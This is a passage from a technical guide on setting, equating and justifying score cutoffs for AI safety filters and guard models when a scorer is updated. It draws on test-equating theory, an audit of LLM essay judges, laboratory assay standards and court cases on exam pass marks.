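It is tempting to fit an ordinary regression that predicts the new score from the old one and read off the prediction at 2.326. Regression pulls predictions towards the mean. With a correlation of r, it multiplies the slope of the linear formula by r:

predicted new score = m₂ + r × (c − m₁) × s₂/s₁.

At r = 0.9 this gives a cutoff of 3.12, which flags 1.8% of harmless responses. Predicting the old score from the new one and solving for 2.326 gives 3.76, which flags 0.5%. The two regressions disagree because each minimises a different prediction error, and neither is designed to keep the same share of responses above the cutoff. Equating gives 3.42 in both directions.

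### Choosing the anchors

If an update only stretches or shifts the scale, every reasonable anchor set gives the same cutoff. Most updates also change how well the scorer separates harmful from harmless responses, and then the cutoff depends on the makeup of the anchor set. Suppose a new scorer leaves harmless scores unchanged but raises the average harmful score from 2 to 3. At a cutoff of 2.326, the old scorer caught 74 of 200 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 98 of 9,800 harmless ones. The first three rows of the table use linear equating.

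| Basis for the new cutoff | New cutoff | False alarms | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless anchors only | 2.33 | 98 | 150 |
| Half harmless, half harmful | 3.19 | 7 | 85 |
| Harmful anchors only | 3.33 | 4 | 74 |
| Same cost ratio as before (k = 3.5) | 2.38 | 85 | 146 |

Matching the cutoffs on harmless anchors preserves the false-positive rate, so the better scorer catches more harmful items. If the anchors are harmful, the true-positive rate is preserved and the improvement shows up as fewer false alarms. The balanced set preserves neither rate, so there is little reason to use it, although many benchmarks are balanced. An operator who chose the old cutoff from a cost ratio has no reason to convert it. It makes more sense to apply the same ratio to the new scorer's error rates, as in the last row.

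Kolen advises boards to make the shared block of questions a "mini version" of the whole test. In Kolen's example, two groups of students each average 75% on a test with equal numbers of two kinds of question, but each group is better at a different kind. If three-quarters of the shared questions are of one kind, the groups average 72.5% and 77.5% on them, and one group wrongly appears stronger. Similarly, if an anchor set had too many chemistry questions, a change in chemistry scores would look like a change in the whole scale.

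### When equated scores are interchangeable

Moses lists six requirements for treating equated scores as interchangeable. The two versions must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. Which version a student takes should make no difference to them, whatever their ability. The conversion should be the same for every group of students, and converting a score to the other version's scale and back should return the original score. Real tests rarely meet all six requirements perfectly, and learned scorers often fall well short.

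Kolen stresses that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty, not content. A guard model whose policy covers four kinds of harm therefore can't be equated with one whose policy covers 14. The formulas will still return a number, but a response that one model scores high and the other scores low may be harmful under one policy and allowed under the other. Equating also requires equal conditions, and changing the prompt template or temperature violates that requirement, so the operator has to score the anchors with the live system's exact settings.

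Even a good conversion can change which users have their responses blocked. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, each scorer flags 98 harmless responses at its 1% cutoff, but only about 53 of these are the same responses. The old scorer would have allowed the other 45 that the new scorer flags. The conversion preserves the rate of false alarms but not individual decisions, so anyone who needs those decisions to stay the same needs a more closely correlated scorer.

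The requirement about groups is the easiest to check. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposed two measures of how much a conversion differs between groups. Large differences are a sign that two tests can't be equated. An operator can compute the conversion separately for each topic or language. Suppose an update adds 1.0 to the scores of harmless chemistry questions, which are 5% of harmless traffic, and 0.3 to all other harmless scores. A new cutoff of 2.70 restores the overall false-positive rate to 1%, but it flags 4.5% of harmless chemistry questions, up from 1%. If the system can recognise chemistry questions reliably, the operator can give them their own cutoff. Otherwise, the update has made the filter worse for chemists, and no single cutoff can fix that.

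### An audit of LLM judges as essay markers

The best test of these methods on language models comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Veerendra Sunkavalli had 12 LLM judges from four providers mark 2,377 essays. Of the essays, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, and the rest were in English.

All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks on the Brazilian essays, between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed greatly in severity. On average, the most lenient judge marked 30 points higher than the humans and the harshest marked 189 points lower, a range of 219 points. On the English essays, two trained human markers differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the range across the judges was 15% to 33%. Correlation doesn't measure such differences, because adding a constant to every mark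 leaves it unchanged.

Severity also changed in all five comparisons of an older model with a newer one from the same provider. Positive numbers mean the newer model gave higher marks.

| Change of model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

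The direction varied even within the Sonnet family, so the effect of one update can't be used to predict the effect of the next. Agreement with the human marks also changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. One provider withdrew a model from Sunkavalli's account partway through the study. An operator who relies on a hosted model should save the old scores on the anchors well before any update, since they may be impossible to get later.

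Sunkavalli then converted the judges' marks to the human scale using essays that humans had already marked. The figures are root-mean-square errors on other essays, averaged over the judges.

| Conversion | Anchor essays | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean | 10 | 167 |
| Mean | 30 | 162 |
| Mean | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Most of the gain came from the first ten anchors. The equipercentile conversion did worse than the simpler ones because it fit random quirks in the 100 essays. A large error remained in every case because a conversion can correct a judge's general harshness but not its differences from human scores on particular essays.

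At a pass mark of 600, whether conversion helps depends on which errors matter more. Before conversion, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Mean conversion with 100 anchors changed these figures to 10% and 16%. This cut total errors by more than half, but the judge still misclassified 26% of essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone. Conversion reduced false fails by 46 percentage points but increased false passes by 15, so it made the results worse overall if a false pass is more than about three times as bad as a false fail. For a harm filter, a false pass is a harmful response that reaches the user, and many operators would consider that much more than three times as bad as a wrongful block.

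Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than correcting one. Sunkavalli had both versions mark the same essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. With 20 essays, this test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human marks was less sensitive and doesn't show the direction or size of a shift, both of which an operator needs to correct it.

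### From essays to harm

The arithmetic of equating works for any numerical score, so the method and the warning about correlation both apply to harm scores. The specific numbers don't carry over, because the judges' severity changed with the rubric's wording and the language even when they scored essays, and all 12 judges are older than today's leading models.

Harmful responses are also much rarer than weak essays, so a hundred random anchors would show almost nothing about how the new scorer rates them. And people seeking harmful answers adapt their wording to get past the scorer, which essay writers don't usually do with a marker.

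The effect of an update also depends on where the cutoff is. A change in the average matters most near the middle of the scale, where a pass mark of 600 falls, but a change in spread can matter as much in the tail, where a strict safety cutoff falls. For example, if an update multiplies every score by 1.3 and harmless scores still average 0, a test of the average will not detect the change, but the false-positive rate at a cutoff of 2.326 rises from 1% to 3.7%.

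The operator can use the same anchors to test whether the spread of scores has changed. For each anchor, the operator calculates the sum of the old and new scores and the difference between them. If the spread hasn't changed, the sums and differences are uncorrelated. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 between the two scorers, stretching the scores by a factor of 1.3 produces a correlation of 0.52 between the sums and differences, and a test with 40 anchors would detect the stretch about 94% of the time.

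### A scale that always means the same false-positive rate

A company that sells a security detector has customers who set their own cutoffs, and it can't ask all of them to change their settings after every update. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a solution from Cisco's AI security group. Each release converts its raw scores to a published score with a fixed meaning:

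| Published score | Share of harmless items that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

To build the conversion, software sorts the new release's raw scores on a large sample of harmless items. It assigns the k-th highest of n scores a false-positive rate of about (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), a standard estimate of the rate on new items. It then joins these points into a rising curve and attaches the published values. In the running example, a raw score of 2.326 becomes 0.30 before the update and 3.424 becomes 0.30 after it, so a customer who blocks at 0.30 doesn't have to change the cutoff. Customers can also use several cutoffs, for example to log items at 0.10 and block them at 0.50.

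This is equipercentile equating to a fixed scale, applied to the whole curve instead of one cutoff. Because each release goes directly to that scale, sampling errors don't build up from one release to the next. It needs many harmless items but no harmful ones. Berlin's rule for the sample size is

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p),

where p is the false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Keeping a 1% rate within a quarter of its target takes 6,400 harmless items, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000.

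Berlin tested the conversion on credit card transactions, fitting it on 59,706 legitimate ones and checking it on 139,315 others. At targets of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the measured rates were 10.05%, 1.02%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%. The last figure is based on only 13 transactions, so the true rate could be between 0.005% and 0.016%. These are good results for new data from the same source. But the test used one detector, without updating it, and included no harmless traffic that changes over time. Berlin acknowledges that such changes would shift the rates at every cutoff.

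The published score fixes the false-positive rate at a given cutoff, but the true-positive rate can still change with the scorer. At the same published cutoff of 0.30, the original scorer in the running example catches 37% of harmful responses, a better one with an average harmful score of 3 catches 75%, and a worse one with an average of 1.5 catches 20%. Berlin accepts this and leaves detection to a separate comparison before release. Customers may also misread a published score of 0.50 as a 50% chance of harm, when it means that one harmless item in a thousand scores that high.

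### Troponin and HbA1c

Clinical laboratories have long had to use cutoffs with instruments that give different readings. When doctors suspect a heart attack, they measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The manufacturers' tests aren't standardised, so Mills, Newby and colleagues, in the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, tell doctors to use limits specific to each test. According to *Adoption of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin for risk stratification of patients*, the limits for an Abbott test of troponin I are 34 nanograms per litre for men and 16 for women. A Roche test of a related protein, troponin T, has limits of 16 and 9. Limits also differ between tests of the same protein, and *Cardiac troponin at the point of care* lists four sensitive bedside tests for troponin I with overall limits from 20.5 to 31.7.

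Each limit is the 99th percentile among healthy people, which gives a 1% false-positive rate. Mills and colleagues explain that researchers can't choose the limit by comparing error rates, because no method of diagnosing a heart attack is both definitive and independent of troponin. The true-positive rate therefore varies, much as it does on Berlin's scale. Applied to a single measurement, the limit detects about 90% of heart attacks when patients arrive at hospital, but as few as 70% in those who arrive within three hours of their first symptoms.

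HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, measures haemoglobin with sugar attached. A result of 48 millimoles per mole or more indicates diabetes at any laboratory in the world, because an international federation defined the exact molecule and created reference methods, and manufacturers calibrate their instruments to them. A US programme also linked the scale to health by tying HbA1c results to a large trial that had established how average blood sugar relates to blood vessel damage, as *Interactions between kidney disease and diabetes* recounts.

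Laboratories still check the scale when they change equipment. A national US health survey replaced its instruments between 2005 and 2010 and ran samples on both the old and the new ones. *Comparison of the Current Diagnostic Criterion of HbA1c* uses the survey's data without conversion because both laboratories had met the US standard throughout. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Diabetes Prevalence and HbA1c Distributions* describes how researchers in Japan, where local laboratories used different methods, sent each laboratory the same standard samples as an anchor set and fitted a line to bring the results onto one scale.

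Standardisation reduces errors but doesn't remove them. Lorde, Elgharably and Kalaria (2023), in *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*, cite an estimate from a trial of 2,166 European laboratories that one in 20 would misreport a patient's HbA1c by 5 units or more. An error of that size could move a patient from 45, below the cutoff for diabetes, to 50, above it.

A shared cutoff causes more errors when the tests behind it aren't standardised. Doctors screen for excess cortisol, a hormone, using a cutoff of 50 nanomoles per litre. In a comparison described by Lorde and colleagues, one manufacturer's test read so low that 19.2% of patients would wrongly have missed a follow-up test. The researchers suggested a cutoff of 31.2 for that test. Separate limits don't always solve the problem. Roche's results for thyroid-stimulating hormone were typically 40% higher than Abbott's,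 but Roche's recommended upper limit was lower. Together with differences in a second hormone test, this meant that the two manufacturers' tests agreed on only 44% of diagnoses of mild thyroid disease. Lorde and colleagues advise laboratories to check how many patients' diagnoses would change, as well as how far the results differ.

Safety scores are more like troponin than HbA1c. Each scorer needs its own cutoff because developers define harm differently, no reference method can settle disputed cases, and little evidence links a given score to later outcomes for people. Developers could share a set of labelled responses, as the Japanese laboratories shared blood samples, but one cutoff could work for many scorers only if they all measured the same kind of harm and ranked responses in nearly the same order.

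### What to do at an update

The operator should prepare the anchor set before any update arrives. It should have a large random sample of harmless responses from live traffic, extra harmless responses on sensitive topics, and harmful responses of each type. It should also include the borderline responses that the expert panel identified. Like the threshold-setting sample, it has to stay out of the scorer's training data. When an update comes, the operator can work through these steps:

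1. Score every anchor with the new scorer, using the live system's exact settings, before the update takes effect. If the old scorer is a hosted model, score the anchors with it again too, in case the provider has changed it.

2. Compare the two sets of scores on harmless anchors. Test for a change in the average and in the spread, and count how many anchors reach the old cutoff, both overall and for each topic and language. Decide in advance how large a change matters, because a big enough sample will detect trivial ones.

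3. Keep the cutoff if nothing important has changed. Otherwise the correction depends on how the operator justified the old cutoff. A limit on false positives calls for a reset on the harmless anchors, or for linear equating if there are few of them. A limit guaranteed with 95% confidence requires applying the Neyman–Pearson rule again, since a plain reset exceeds the limit about half the time. If the cutoff came from a cost ratio, estimate the new error rates and find the cutoff with the lowest total cost.

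4. Check the harmful anchors at the new cutoff. Suppose the old scorer caught 74 of 200 and the new one catches 60, having missed 30 that the old one caught and caught 16 that it missed. If the scorers were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in 20. Someone should read the 30 new misses, because a few severe ones could be a reason to reject the update even if the total has improved.

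5. Run both scorers on live traffic for a short time, with the old one still making the decisions. Count the responses on which they disagree and have people label a sample. This can reveal problems with kinds of text that the anchors don't cover.

6. Return to the expert panel if the definition of harm has changed, for example because a new policy allows political argument or forbids a type of medical advice. Equating would carry the old definition over to the new scorer. The panel has to relabel the anchors and choose new borderline responses, and the operator then sets the cutoff from the beginning.

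## Judging whether a cutoff is defensible

Someone who has to approve a cutoff, such as an auditor or a regulator, needs to know what would count as a good justification. Testing specialists argued about this in the 1970s, when one of them claimed that no pass mark could be well justified.

### Are all cutoffs arbitrary?

Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, reviewed six ways of setting pass marks and concluded that each is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". The 1978 journal version started the wider dispute.

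Glass's most striking evidence was an experiment in which eight judges set pass marks for the same 180-question professional exam by two methods. The pass mark was 69% correct under one method and 46% under the other. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower one. These pass rates are rough because he had no actual scores and assumed an average of 50%, but the 23-point gap between the marks doesn't depend on that assumption.

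Glass also objected to choosing a cutoff based on how bad each kind of error is. Someone has to judge that first, and the answer will vary from person to person. In his view, the calculation only hides this arbitrary step. His objection applies directly to k, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

He suggested judging only whether results get better or worse, and changing any existing cutoff gradually. His example was a Florida school district that replaced its definition of intellectual disability in 1975. So many pupils moved into ordinary classes with unprepared teachers that the district restored the old definition within about a month.

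Shepard's 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, describes two replies to the objection that pass marks are arbitrary. James Popham argued that "arbitrary" can mean either capricious or based on judgement. A pass mark always depends on judgement, but the judgement can be careful and reasoned. Popham and others also argued that if someone has to pass or fail candidates anyway, a flawed standard is better than none.

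Shepard accepts that choosing a cutoff carefully helps but doesn't think this refutes Glass. People just above and just below a pass mark are almost indistinguishable, however carefully a panel chose the mark. In the running example, a cutoff of 1.448 blocks a response that scores 1.46, which has a 4.9% chance of being harmful, and allows one that scores 1.44, which has a 4.7% chance.

Glass is right that evidence can't single out one score, but some scores are easier to defend than others. In the running example, a cutoff of 3.0 implies that a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm, and a cutoff of 0 implies that a miss is 362 times as bad. An operator can reject both cutoffs without knowing the exact value of k.

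The remaining disagreement may also matter less than Glass feared. If reasonable people put k anywhere from 10 to 30, the best cutoff is between 1.25 and 1.80. If k is really 20, the total loss from errors is 3% above the minimum with a cutoff of 1.25 and 8% above it with a cutoff of 1.80. But his objection still largely holds for very rare and severe harms, where estimates of the right ratio can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

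His alternative suits a team that wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last one, but it can't be used to run a filter, which has to allow or block each response. Shepard makes a similar distinction between certifying individuals, which may require a cutoff, and evaluating a school programme, which usually doesn't.

The second reply also needs evidence. According to Shepard, its supporters must show that the decisions would happen anyway and that the benefits of a standard outweigh its errors. A filter is optional, so a reviewer should ask whether it is better than no filter. In the running example, the cutoff of 1.448 is better than no filter only if k is above about 5.

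### Procedural, internal and external evidence

Pass marks depend on judgement, but they can still be assessed. In *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, the measurement theorist Michael Kane (1994) separates the assumption that a pass mark matches the stated standard of performance from the assumption that this standard suits the decision. For a safety filter, the cutoff has to match the definition of harm, and that definition has to suit the product.

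Kane's framework uses procedural, internal and external evidence, as *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (2017) explains.

Procedural evidence concerns how people reached the cutoff. A reviewer should ask for the written definition of harm, the panel's first-round judgements, and the cost ratio k with the reasons for it. The dates matter too, because every cutoff implies some value of k, and an operator who already has a favourite cutoff can present the implied ratio as the reason for choosing it. The ratio is more convincing if someone with authority fixed it before anyone calculated how much traffic each cutoff would block. Good procedure isn't enough by itself. The 1992 panels for the US national school test followed well-documented procedures and still set inconsistent pass marks.

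The operator can test whether the result is stable by repeating the calculation on a second sample, with labels from other annotators, and with slightly different cutoffs. In the running example, moving the cutoff by 0.1 in either direction raises the total loss at k = 20 by less than 1%, but it changes the number of false alarms from 723 to about 870 or 596. The choice between these cutoffs therefore makes little difference to the operator but affects more than a hundred users in every 10,000 responses.

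A reviewer shouldn't expect different methods to agree exactly. If a panel's borderline responses suggest a cutoff of 1.1 and a cost ratio suggests 1.448, the operator should publish both and explain the choice. Kane, writing in The Bar Examiner, a magazine for officials who run US bar exams, leaves that choice to the people responsible for policy, informed by statistics.

Reviewers can check the filter's decisions against external evidence, which comes from outside the process that set the cutoff. Appeals are the easiest source, but the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those blocked. Suppose 10% of wrongly blocked users appeal, but only 2% of correctly blocked users do. The 865 blocks in the running example would then lead to about 75 appeals, of which 72 should succeed. The success rate would be 96%, even though only 84% of all the blocks were mistakes. Appeals also don't cover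 harmful responses that got through. Incident reports do, but only when someone notices the harm and traces it to the response.

Independent experts can provide better evidence by labelling a random sample of both blocked and allowed responses without seeing the scores or the verdicts. Agreement with another company's guard model is much weaker evidence, because that model's cutoff also needs a justification. Glass made the same point about checking one exam's pass mark against another's.

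### Testing standards and the courts

The testing profession's rules are in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME) publish jointly. The current edition dates from 2014. Cizek and colleagues reprint the main requirements on cutoffs from the 1999 edition, and most have a close equivalent for a safety filter.

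| Requirement for a test | Equivalent for a safety filter |
|---|---|
| Document the reasons and procedures behind the cutoff | Publish the cost ratio or error limit and the calculation that turned it into a score |
| Describe the experts' selection, training and level of agreement, and whether they judged independently | Give the same details for panellists and annotators, including any language models |
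| Let the experts use their knowledge in a reasonable way | Have chemists judge the chemistry responses |
| Where feasible, base cutoffs on sound data that relate scores to relevant outcomes | Use labelled responses from live traffic, and incident records |
| Report the measurement error near the cutoff | Report how much scores change when a user rewords the same request |
| Estimate how many people would get the same result on a second test | Estimate how many responses would get the same verdict |

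The last two rows need some care. Suppose users reword their requests, and the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.9 within both the harmful and the harmless responses. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the standard error of measurement is √(1 − 0.9), or 0.32. About 95% of all responses would get the same verdict both times, but most of those are harmless responses that score far below the cutoff. An operator should also report that about 29% of the responses blocked the first time would get through the second time.

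The three associations are now revising the *Standards*. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) reports that measurement specialists asked for the new edition to cover AI and machine learning.

The *Standards* aren't law, but US courts often accept them as authority, and judges tend to distrust experts whose opinions seriously conflict with them. Kraus (2022) reviews court cases about tests, and three of them concern pass marks:

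- In *Golden Rule Life Insurance Co. v. Mathias*, an insurer challenged an Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents. The court found that the passing score was arbitrary and unrelated to competence. It also objected to some of the exam's subjects and to the lack of pretesting.
- In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, the courts found that a New York teachers' test had a disparate impact on African American and Latino teachers. The passing score had no connection with job performance, and there was no adequate analysis of what the job required.
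- In *Marquez v. Medical Board of California*, state law required the board to set a passing score by formal resolution. The board had used a recommended score of 184 without ever adopting it. The court ordered it to set a score formally and to let the applicant retake the exam.

As Kraus describes them, these decisions depended on whether the responsible body had properly adopted the score and could connect it to the job. None required proof that it was the only correct score. This is close to Popham's position. It also suggests asking any operator that uses a supplier's preset of 0.5 who with authority over the policy adopted it, and why.

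The cases aren't direct precedents for AI filters. Due process claims can be brought only against government bodies and organisations closely tied to them. In another case in the review, a court held that the private board that runs a medical licensing exam was neither. The same would probably be true of a private AI company, unless it ran its filter for a government.

### What developers disclose

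Developers publish much less about their cutoffs than exam boards do. As of August 2026, OpenAI's moderation guide describes a service that returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harm. The guide recommends using the overall flag for a first decision, but it doesn't give the cutoffs behind the flags or their error rates.

In the guide's one worked example, an image from a war film scored 0.86 for violence, which the service flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it didn't. If each flag is a simple cutoff, the one for violence is at or below 0.86 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38. The output names the model only as "omni-moderation-latest", so a log of such results wouldn't show which version produced a score. OpenAI warns that policies may need recalibration after upgrades, but developers can act on this only if they notice that the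 model has changed.

LionGuard is a set of classifiers for Singaporean English whose developers publish their cutoffs. A revision of its configuration file, titled *update thresholds*, lists three cutoffs for each category and marks every classifier as uncalibrated.

| Category | High recall | Balanced | High precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | −0.341 | −0.186 | −0.008 |
| Harassment | −0.571 | −0.471 | −0.471 |
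| Public harm | −0.713 | −0.632 | −0.576 |
| Self-harm | −0.663 | −0.617 | −0.608 |
| Sexual | −0.234 | 0.044 | 0.277 |
| Toxic | 0.098 | 0.315 | 0.523 |
| Violent | −0.505 | −0.343 | −0.343 |

These are ridge classifiers, which are trained on labels coded −1 and +1, so their usual cutoff is 0. Most of the published cutoffs are well below 0, probably because harmful examples were rare in training. The developers evidently didn't just accept the default, and the three options let users choose which error they would rather avoid. For harassment and violence, however, the "balanced" and "high precision" cutoffs are the same. The file gives no error rates, sample or target for any of the cutoffs, so a user can't tell how many people the "balanced" self-harm cutoff of −0.617 would miss.

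The work on Google's Gemini probes comes somewhat closer to justifying its cutoffs, because it explains that they were chosen to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates. Cisco states a false-positive rate for each published score on its detector scale and lets customers choose the cutoff. No AI laboratory or regulator appears to have published a safety cutoff in 2025 or 2026 together with its definition of harm, cost ratio and measured error rates. The Medical Council of Canada's 2025 report did the equivalent for a medical exam, including both rounds of judgements and the resulting failure rates.

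Developers reasonably worry that attackers could use such details, and an attacker who can see scores would benefit from knowing the cutoff. But a developer can keep the cutoff private, or show it only to auditors, and still publish the definition, the cost ratio and the error rates.

### A completed record

The record below is for the invented operator in the running example, who chose the cutoff on one random sample of traffic and measured its error rates on another. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals. In this record, about five in six blocked responses are harmless. A critic who finds that unacceptable can argue for a lower k, or for sending these responses to a reviewer instead of blocking them.

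| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Blocks responses from a general chatbot in English. Weapons and child abuse have separate scorers and cutoffs. |
| Definition of harm | Policy version 4: the response gives practical help with injuring, threatening or defrauding someone. A panel of 12 wrote the borderline examples. |
| Scorer | Cost model version 2.3, prompt template 7. The operator keeps a copy of the weights. |
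| Threshold-setting sample | 10,000 random responses from September 2026, of which 200 were harmful. None were in the training data. |
| Test sample | 10,000 other random responses from October 2026, of which 200 were harmful. Prevalence 2.0% (1.7% to 2.3%). |
| Labels | Two annotators judged each response without seeing its score. A panellist settled disagreements. |
| Cost ratio | k = 20. A miss does 100 times the damage of a wrongful block, but four in five blocked users would find the same help elsewhere. The head of policy approved this before seeing any block rates. |
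| Cutoff | 1.448, which had the lowest total cost at k = 20. |
| Harmful responses caught | 142 of 200, or 71% (64% to 77%). |
| Harmless responses blocked | 723 of 9,800, or 7.4% (6.9% to 7.9%). |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 142 of 865, or 16% (14% to 19%). |
| Alternatives rejected | A cutoff of 1.0 would cost 2,195 and one of 2.326 would cost 2,618, compared with 1,883. |
| Sensitivity to k | The best cutoff would be 1.80 at k = 10 and 1.25 at k = 30. Below k = 5, no filter would be better. |
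| Known weaknesses | The filter allows six of the panel's nine borderline responses. Nobody has tested it on other languages or on disguised requests. |
| Events that trigger a review | A change to the scorer, its settings or the chatbot; a doubling or halving of the share of stored harmless responses that reach the cutoff; a prevalence below 1% or above 4%, which would move the best cutoff to 1.80 or 1.09; a new harm policy or language; any serious incident involving an allowed response. |
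| Expiry | October 2027, even if none of these events occurs. |
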